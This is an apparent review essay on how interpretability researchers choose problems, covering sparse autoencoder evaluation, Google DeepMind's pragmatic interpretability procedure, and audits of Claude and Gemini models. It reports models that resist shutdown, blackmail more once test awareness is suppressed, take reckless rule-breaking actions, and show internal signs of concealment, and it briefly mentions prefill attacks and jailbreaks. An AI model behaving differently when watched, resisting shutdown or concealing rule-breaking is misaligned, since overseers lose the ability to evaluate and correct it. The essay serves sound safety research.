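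The system card supports a more modest conclusion than Google DeepMind's account of this episode, which says that interpretability researchers fixed a broken safety evaluation and revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. That rate comes from the most effective of 14 vectors and amounts to eight or nine scenarios, too few to distinguish it from Claude Sonnet 4's 11%. Steering produced misaligned actions in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of a set about financial crime.

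Another problem is that a vector meant to represent "this is a test" might also contain something like "behave ethically". Subtracting it would then remove some of the model's good behaviour and cause the misalignment it appeared to reveal. Comparing against random features can't rule this out, because they wouldn't contain the same mixture. Anthropic thinks this explanation is unlikely because its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but says it can't rule it out. Google DeepMind takes the same view.

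Anthropic also checked whether these features mattered when nobody was steering the model. It collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version, because the final version mentioned testing so often that too few other responses were left to analyse. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that awareness of testing affects the model's ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation had other causes.

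Models whose behaviour outside tests is already known would allow a better check. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when they were being evaluated. Researchers can steer such a model and see whether it returns to its known behaviour or does something new. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering itself, may also help researchers judge how far to trust these experiments. It reports that some of its own checks failed and that effects varied between models.

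Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its account of the steering experiment mentions no change to the release. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons. The results show that the 0% result was less reliable than it seemed, though, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* points out, they don't suggest that the model was secretly misaligned. Anthropic recommended more realistic tests and routine audits of models' internals before release.

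### What later system cards report

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment assessment, when researchers looked inside the model while it was breaking rules, they regularly found signs of concealment and strategic manipulation, even when its written reasoning contained none. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Labels can be wrong, but this is the most direct evidence so far against Segerie's hope that people could rely on the chain of thought alone.

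Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was breaking the rules when it took these actions. Such findings could help developers choose a remedy. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown when researchers made its instructions clearer, but clearer instructions may do little for a model that already knows it is breaking them.

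Decisions that these analyses changed are harder to find. Mythos Preview had to go through a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before Anthropic's staff could use it in agentic tools. *Section 4a* says that the team involved included people from interpretability. That gave them a part in a decision about access, though the summary doesn't say that an interpretability finding changed the outcome.

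Anthropic did change its official assessment of risk later in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to a series of disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This behaviour seems to have influenced the assessment more than interpretability findings did.

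Anthropic's public announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, also relies on behavioural evidence, using an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour to support its statement about alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a problem that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 had exposed but not solved.

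### Where the useful problems came from

The published cases began in several different ways.

| Case | What prompted the work | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing game | A safety goal: finding hidden goals | Some teams used internals to find a planted goal |
| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Curiosity, during an audit before release | Less trust in a perfect test score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 answering in the wrong language | A visible fault | The team traced it to badly translated training data |
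| Rule-breaking by the Mythos models | Harmful actions during testing | Signs that the models knew they were breaking rules |
| Gemini resisting shutdown | Worrying behaviour | Reading the chain of thought was enough |
| Induction heads | Basic research | More capable models |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported the wrong-language case, which is the clearest example of developers using a model's internals to find something they could correct. The fault was a nuisance rather than a danger, but the same approach could work on a more serious one. No developer in these cases reports delaying or cancelling a release because of what researchers found in a model's activations.

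The steering work is hard to classify as driven by either curiosity or a safety goal. Google DeepMind says it began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The steered model blackmailed people more often. Some vectors stopped it mentioning tests without having this effect, so the researchers had to keep experimenting. Curiosity led them to the experiment, but they were already working on a new model with a test that Anthropic could no longer trust. If they had been curious about a toy model instead, their work would have been much less likely to affect anyone's view of a release.

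Six cases are far too few to compare the success rates of different ways of choosing problems. Five of them come from Anthropic, which studied its own models and decided what to publish. Nobody has counted how often researchers looked inside a model and found nothing useful. Other companies may have relevant experience with probes or audits that they haven't described publicly.

The table also credits each result only to the last project in a longer chain. Amodei writes that Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders because most individual neurons in language models responded to many unrelated concepts. The researchers who chose that problem were trying to understand networks in general, and other people later used the tool to compare versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an audit.

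## What did sparse autoencoders teach about choosing by an internal metric?

From late 2023, several of the best-known interpretability teams worked on improving sparse autoencoders, and this work led to the ones that helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5. For much of that time, the teams judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reproduced a model's activations. Some of the teams later published tests in which much simpler methods performed better. Their papers and posts make this the best-documented case of interpretability researchers choosing a problem together.

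### One neuron, many concepts

Researchers who wanted to explain a network piece by piece had to decide what the pieces were. Even the obvious choice, a single neuron, can be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so someone who sees that it is active learns very little about what the model is doing.

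One possible explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts come up at a time, because they then seldom interfere. Each set of activations would be a sum of a few of these combinations, and anyone who recovered all the combinations could tell which concepts were present. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, started from the same idea, and both teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the combinations.

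An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activations **x** into a longer list of feature strengths **f**, and the decoder uses those strengths to build a reconstruction, **x̂**:

**f** = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(**x** − **b**<sub>d</sub>) + **b**<sub>e</sub>)

**x̂** = *W*<sub>d</sub>**f** + **b**<sub>d</sub>

*W*<sub>e</sub> and *W*<sub>d</sub> are tables of learned weights, **b**<sub>e</sub> and **b**<sub>d</sub> are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is the direction that represents one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

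|**x** − **x̂**|² + *λ*(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every feature the SAE uses. Suppose that turning on a feature at strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, so using the feature lowers the total loss. If *λ* is 0.3, the penalty is 0.6, and the loss is lower with the feature off.

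Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers hoped that training an SAE to rebuild activations from a few parts would produce understandable features. This seemed to happen in the 2023 work on a one-layer model, where Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of which people could recognise. The team also spent some time looking for a number that would show whether the method was working, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

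### What a score of 97% leaves out

Many researchers used a score called loss recovered. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Researchers measure the loss with the model running normally, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, and with those activations set to zero. The score is the share of the damage from zeroing that the reconstruction avoids:

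loss recovered = (*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>SAE</sub>) / (*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>model</sub>)

Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.0, its loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, and its loss with the activations removed is 10.0. The reconstruction recovers (10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0), or 97%.

That score sounds nearly perfect partly because removing the activations raises the loss so much. If removing them had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 80%. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) suggest instead measuring the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. Their largest SAE, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 98.2% on the usual measure. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

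Loss recovered is also an average over ordinary text, so rare concepts barely affect it. Suppose a concept related to deception matters for one word in 10,000, and an SAE that misses it raises the loss on those words by 5. The average loss rises by 0.0005, and loss recovered falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to alert an auditor looking for deception that anything is missing.

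Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited entries could give every possible activation its own entry. Such a dictionary would list the activations without explaining their parts.

### The race for better reconstructions

After the 2023 papers, several teams tried to show that SAEs could work on large models. Anthropic trained one with 34 million features, but only 12 million were still in use by the end of training. Gao and colleagues reduced the unused share to 7% in their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4.

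Teams also competed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. An SAE can usually rebuild activations more accurately if it uses more features at once, but people then have more features to interpret. A new design counted as an improvement if it rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold that a feature must pass before it counts as active.

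*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight autoencoder designs from October 2023 to December 2024, six of which appeared within 14 weeks in the spring and summer of 2024. Work on sparse autoencoders continued after that, and Arb Research's 2025 review still listed more works under sparse coding than under any other interpretability topic.

### Tests against simpler methods

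In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAEs help detect users who ask a model for something harmful. They expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for something like a word count. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

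An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.05, so the reconstructions had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

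Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They asked whether someone choosing among five standard kinds of probe would get better results if SAE probes were also available. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and tested it on another. This guards against trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the final test.

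With plenty of training data, the person would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but didn't respond to it in French.

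The results depended on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one task, using features from a whole text instead of only its last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed standard probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the standard probes a better method for using the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the team describes these results as substantially more negative than those it had posted a few months earlier.

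Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the eight SAE designs. Newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the small difference could have been due to chance. A year of progress on reconstruction had produced no clear improvement on this practical task. The team had good reason to hope for a better result, since Rajamanoharan had led the work on two of the designs and Nanda had helped create two others.

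*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detecting a concept in text and steering a model to include it in its answers. It used 500 concepts from an existing list of SAE feature labels. The detection score works as in the harmful-intent test. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and requires an answer to include the concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
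|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a language model to spot the concept or include it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Train a small set of extra weights on examples | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, chosen by label | Use the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen by examples | Use the feature that best separates labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

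SAEs did worse than a simple subtraction at both detection and steering. Choosing features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, so much of the detection gap came from poor feature labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels, which a language model wrote, often describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

### Better labels and a stronger case for SAEs

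Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled features using the topic tags that users add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites' topics, the features steered a model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

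This shows that some SAE features work much better than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had already found a good feature, whereas a safety team usually starts with a concept and needs a feature to match. They also took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Some of the improvement may have come from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with the new labels. They describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for research than for products.

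SAEs have since beaten the alternatives on at least one practical task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a method that matches mathematical statements across formal proof languages by comparing the SAE features they activate, with more weight on rare features. The method beat every baseline in tests that varied the model layer and the size of the SAE. A random dictionary of the same size did worse than ordinary activations on every task, so the features' learned directions mattered. Without the extra weight on rare features, the SAE lost to ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. The task has little to do with safety, but the result suggests that some of the negative results depended on how researchers used the features.

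### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

Researchers also scored SAEs in other ways, such as by how easily a language model could describe their features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores show that an SAE has found a model's real features. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

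On real language models, the team compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, versus 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 versus 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test of editing a model's knowledge.

A team that relied on these scores would have had trouble telling a well-trained dictionary from a partly random one. But the results don't show that SAEs learn nothing. In one of the partly random versions, each feature's direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves room to learn a good deal.

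Replacing reconstruction with practical-sounding benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. At some standard settings, two of them gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs trained. Chanin also trained four similar variants three times each, changing only the random starting point, and on many measures a different variant won each time. A team that ran such a test only once could have spent months building on a design that won by chance.

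The most reliable of the six measures used the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it did not separate similar designs well. Reconstruction error separated them more clearly and consistently than any of the six. Researchers may have relied on it for so long partly because it took little compute and could detect small improvements, even though those improvements did not clearly make SAEs more useful.

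### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in a way they had not planned to test. While preparing the data on harmful intent, they noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team corrected this and similar problems before running the comparison, so the ordinary probes that beat the SAEs benefited from data that SAEs had helped to clean.

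Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical in the dataset. When the team asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. They later found that an ordinary probe could also have exposed the problem. But on the mislabelled sentences, the feature was much more accurate than the ordinary probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

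A discovery is easier to reproduce with a simple method once somebody knows what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found the problem using an SAE before they tried the ordinary probe, and Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. A fairer comparison would be to give one team an SAE and another team simpler tools, and count the faults each finds in data new to both.

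SAEs have also revealed unexpected things inside models. Google DeepMind credits them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models plan ahead without saying so. SAEs also helped in the hidden-goal audit. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that SAEs are good for suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

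Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern. Researchers used SAEs to find the features related to fake content, but the vector that best suppressed the model's awareness of being tested came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs may therefore help auditors most at the start of an investigation, when they don't yet know what to build a probe for. Nobody has measured how often SAEs give auditors a useful lead or how often they mislead them.

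### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving basic SAE research lower priority. Their own probing results alone would not have persuaded them, but other teams had found similar weaknesses when using SAEs to probe models, steer them, or remove dangerous knowledge from them. The clearest successes mostly involved simple concepts or unusual situations. The team thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find useful tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

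It kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating mysterious behaviour, and still saw value in research on their specific flaws. It advised against further work aimed mainly at improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

The Google DeepMind team later blamed much of its slow progress on how it had measured success. The team said that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations understandable. It had shown that the method still worked on large models and had found designs with lower error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what an SAE with a given error could do. Nanda places the unproductive period slightly later, in the first half of 2024, and recalls why the available metrics were appealing: "this is a number and we can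 try to do better on this".

SAE developers warned about this early. Bricken and colleagues said in 2023 that they had no satisfactory measure of success. Gao and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that a better trade-off was not the end goal, and proposed several other measures. Researchers kept competing on the metric even though they knew it was flawed, probably because it still gave them a clear way to show that each new design beat the last.

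### Would earlier tests have helped?

By the middle of 2024, researchers could have tested whether SAE features classify text better than ordinary probes, which they had been training for years. Gao and colleagues had already checked whether individual features could classify text from 61 datasets. The features did well, but the team compared them with individual channels of the model's activations, which are a weak baseline for the same reason that single neurons are hard to interpret. An ordinary probe would have been a much stronger baseline because it uses all the channels at once.

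A test in late 2023 would have been less informative. The best-known SAE then was trained on a one-layer model that was far too simple to recognise harmful intent, so researchers could reasonably have blamed a failure on the small model or the early SAE design. Smith and colleagues still find it very hard to tell which problems with SAEs are fixable. They are also no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

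Repeating the same test for each new design would have helped more than a single early result. Seven of the eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues compared were available by the end of July 2024. If teams had run a broad probing test on each one as it appeared, they would probably have seen by that summer, about seven months before the negative results came out, that lower reconstruction error was not making SAEs clearly better for probing. The diagnosis is therefore convincing for work on improving SAE designs.

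Failure on probing and steering tests is less convincing as a reason to have abandoned SAEs altogether. These tests begin with a concept researchers already have in mind, so a tool could fail them and still be good at finding unexpected concepts. If the whole field had dropped SAEs after a failed probing test in mid-2024, Anthropic would not have had them for its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following year, and might have missed the change in features related to fake content.

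But researchers could have stopped trying to improve reconstruction and kept using the SAEs they had. By June 2024, they had trained SAEs on some of the most capable models of the time, and could have spent more of the following months using them to investigate those models. It is uncertain whether they would have made the same discoveries with those earlier SAEs, because the comparison of eight designs measured only probing. To find out, researchers could plant several faults in a dataset or a model, give different teams SAEs with different reconstruction errors, and count the faults each team finds.

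## Does starting from a safety goal lead to better problems?

After its year on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that researchers should decide which safety goal a project serves and how to measure progress toward it before spending months on a method. In December 2025 the team published a full procedure for this, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, along with several projects that it thinks show the procedure working.

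### From a safety goal to a task

The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well. A researcher starts with a theory of impact, which Google DeepMind calls a theory of change, and picks an intermediate goal from it as the North Star. The North Star usually concerns future models, so the researcher can't test it directly and looks for a proxy task to try on today's models.

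| Theory of impact | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Catch an AI that schemes against its developers | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model a known goal and see whether people who don't know it can find it |
| Catch an AI that schemes against its developers | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that models tell unprompted, such as denying that they faked a test |
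| Measure how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress test-aware behaviour in a current model |
| Improve fine-tuning directly | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data where every example has the cue, and stop the model learning it |

Researchers judge a proxy task by asking whether success at it would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. The team thinks lowering a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error fails this test because it has no clear North Star. The team also has doubts about the lie detection task, and thinks it would be reasonable to set lie detection aside until someone finds better natural examples of deception.

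These proxy tasks are much like the "downstream tasks" that Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has discussed. Google DeepMind added the North Star because success on a task can show that a finding is true without showing that it matters.

Nanda describes the same process as a series of filters. The team lists everything it could do to help AGI go well, then keeps only what is essential to that outcome, suits the skills of interpretability researchers, and can be studied on current models. Those skills include working with activations and explaining odd behaviour when several explanations seem to fit.

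After choosing a problem, researchers first try the methods that take the least effort, even if they chose the problem because they expected only interpretability to solve it. They might reword the prompt, read the model's reasoning, train a probe or use a steering vector. They might also try a prefill attack, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. They develop a new method only when the standard ones fail.

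One reader of the team's post compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamp post first, because you will find them sooner if they are there. Starting with what is easiest does less harm when researchers are choosing methods than when they are choosing problems. Someone who tries a prompt that doesn't work loses an afternoon, but a field that studies only the problems prompts can solve may never get to the others.

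### Focused and exploratory projects

In a focused project, researchers choose a proxy task near the start and use it to decide what to try next. In an exploratory project, they start in a setting that resembles future AI systems, follow their curiosity for a fixed time, and then look for a proxy task that would show whether they have found anything.

The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. During that time, researchers stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, they ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they still have no proxy task, Google DeepMind advises extending the exploration at most once, for another fixed period.

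The task at the end can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, as long as the task isn't only about interpretability's own concepts. For example, a researcher might report that a feature seems to represent awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind and anyone who distrusts feature labels would find that claim more convincing if steering with a vector for that concept made the model blackmail people more often.

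Researchers can also start with a tentative task and change it after a few days. The team did this when it searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour and signs that the model knew it was being tested. It found some of both, and in one transcript the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The team says this work was much less productive before it had a safety goal, or "North Star", in mind.

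### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, because it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. The team studying this ultimately wanted to be able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned has an innocent explanation. They were therefore looking for a cause, and had no particular reason to use the model's internals to find it.

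Methods that use activations take a lot of compute on a model of that size, so the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. They then tested the explanation it suggested by rewording the prompt. The model stopped resisting, and they ended the investigation there. Starting with the simplest method saved them from a much longer study of circuits or features.

The reworded prompt is probably better evidence than Gemini's written reasoning. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) defend written reasoning as evidence mainly on hard tasks, where a model has to write out its steps to get the right answer. They say it is often unfaithful on easy tasks. Disabling a script is easy, so Gemini could have done it for reasons it never wrote down. Even the reworded prompt doesn't rule out that Gemini mildly prefers to finish its work but will still follow a clear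 order to the contrary. That would matter if a later model had a stronger preference and ignored the order.

Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. A 2026 post co-written by Nanda compares how well models solve problems without writing anything down. The odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times higher for OpenAI's Astra than for the next-best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra could also do 7.2 arithmetic steps in a row in one pass through its layers, compared with 4.1 for the next-best models. It will still make sense to try reading the reasoning first, since it takes little effort, but researchers should expect it to fail more often.

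### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did their project in the MATS training programme, under Google DeepMind's team. They wanted more control over fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. If a misleading cue always matches the right answer in the training data, such as a hospital's stamp on every scan that shows a disease, a model can score perfectly by learning the cue, and nothing in the data will correct it. A capable language model could similarly learn to behave well only when it notices signs that it is in training.

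Their proxy task was to stop a model learning such a cue when all the training examples contained it, without changing the data. They first tried several ideas that didn't work, including removing the unwanted concept from the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust the weights. They also tried several datasets. The method that worked removes the concept from the activations while the model trains. If **h** is the list of activations and **u** is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the model continues from

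**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**

This subtracts the part of **h** that points along **u**. Since that part no longer affects the answer, the model can't improve its score by relying on it. When a concept spans several directions, the researchers remove them all. The method can reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways.

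Because the task stayed the same, the researchers could tell when a method had failed and try another on the same problem. The ban on changing the data also mattered, because a developer who can clean the data should do that first, so a method that competes with cleaning might never be worth using.

The task covers only part of the North Star, though. Casademunt and Juang knew which concepts were unwanted, but a developer may not know what cue a model has picked up. Success on the task therefore shows that a developer can block a cue once someone has found it.

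### What reasoning training changes

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also in MATS, began without a proxy task. They wanted to know what a base model, which has learned only to predict text, gains from the extra training that turns it into a reasoning model. They took text that the reasoning model had written and compared the two models' predictions at each word using KL divergence. In its usual form, this is

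*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that one model gives to a possible next word and *q*(*x*) is the probability from the other. To take invented numbers, suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 50% chance and the base model gives it 1%. If we group all other words together, the divergence is about 1.61. If the chances are 2% and 1%, it is about 0.004.

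The two models agreed on most words. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. When the researchers gave the base model the word "Wait", it continued reasonably well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points.

To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text, the reasoning model determined when it should backtrack, and a steering vector made it do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They found their proxy task only after making the discovery, but the test could still have proved them wrong.

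This project is the least clearly relevant to safety of the three. Google DeepMind's stated North Star is understanding what models learn in reasoning training, and it argues that because this setting is so important, the proxy task only has to test the insight. But nobody has said which auditor or developer would act differently because of the result. It is more obviously useful to someone who wants to improve a cheap model. A team can therefore follow the whole procedure and still choose a problem with a vague benefit to safety, if it accepts a North Star such as "understand" something.

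### Looking for what ordinary training cannot fix

Another approach is to look for problems that ordinary machine learning handles poorly. Ordinary training works well when developers can produce examples of a behaviour and tell good ones from bad. Such training can usually reduce flattery or improve resistance to jailbreaks, so interpretability is unlikely to do better on those problems. Interpretability has a better chance when developers can't judge the behaviour, as when a model writes code with a flaw too subtle for reviewers to spot, or when they can't collect the right data. For example, a model that waits for a real chance to escape may behave perfectly in every test, leaving developers with no examples of the bad behaviour to train against.

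This advice agrees with Google DeepMind's on the fine-tuning project, which is about data that nobody can fix. The advice would have steered researchers away from studying Gemini's resistance to shutdown, which was easy to produce and easy to see. A prompt was indeed enough in that case, but the investigation was still worth doing because the team learned how to respond to worrying behaviour. Google DeepMind allows for such cases because it considers careful investigation one of its researchers' strengths, whether or not they use a model's internals.

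Looking only for problems that ordinary training can't solve also ignores how much compute each method needs. A developer can train an ordinary classifier to recognise harmful requests, but a probe can use less compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team helped put probes into Google's production defences against misuse. A researcher who considered only whether another method could do the job might never have started working on probes.

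### Exploring first at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic relies less on proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind, which asked Lindsey to compare the two approaches, the team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and any other method until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

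One of Lindsey's MATS projects, led by Christina Lu, started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the direction along which the model's activations varied most seemed to represent being the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value on this direction would make it harder to jailbreak and less oddly flattering, without making it less capable. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had demanded a proxy task at the start.

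Lindsey's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a stronger argument against optimising for a task too early. The researchers wanted to know how often the model misbehaved once it no longer thought it was being tested. If they had searched for the vectors that produced the most misbehaviour, they could have found vectors that caused the misbehaviour directly, rather than by suppressing test awareness. They could safely optimise how well a vector suppressed test awareness, but that alone didn't show what the vectors were doing.

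Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work with looser rules because it has good taste in problems and is among the first to study new models. Someone with early access to a new model is likely to find something interesting even without much of a plan. A student working on an open model that hundreds of people have already studied can't count on that. The team's taste is harder to assess because outsiders see the projects that worked but not the ones it abandoned.

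### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising it. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that is triggered only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". If 90 of 100 lies in a test set contain such an admission, the detector could catch 90% of them, but it would catch only 5% of a more strategic model's lies if five in 100 contained one. Researchers who kept improving the test score might only get better at spotting admissions.

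The team advises researchers to check regularly for ways the proxy task could diverge from the goal, try the method on different data, and replace the task if it no longer measures progress toward the North Star. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open when to replace the task. Researchers can't directly measure the gap between the proxy and the goal, because the models they are worried about don't exist yet. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

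More precise claims would help. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish evidence that two things go together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request shows only that the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, that shows a causal effect on the prompts the researchers tried, but not that the same change will work against a new jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues think this kind of analysis can complement proxy tasks by specifying when success should carry over to new cases.

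Researchers also disagree about which proxies will remain useful. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that models built to resemble future ones may be better proxies than today's natural problems. The commenter's example was prefill attacks, which may work now only because current models don't check for them. Researchers could teach a model about these attacks and see whether they still work. A member of the team agreed that this can test one narrow prediction, but preferred to study real behaviour when a good example exists, and doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial models would reveal much.

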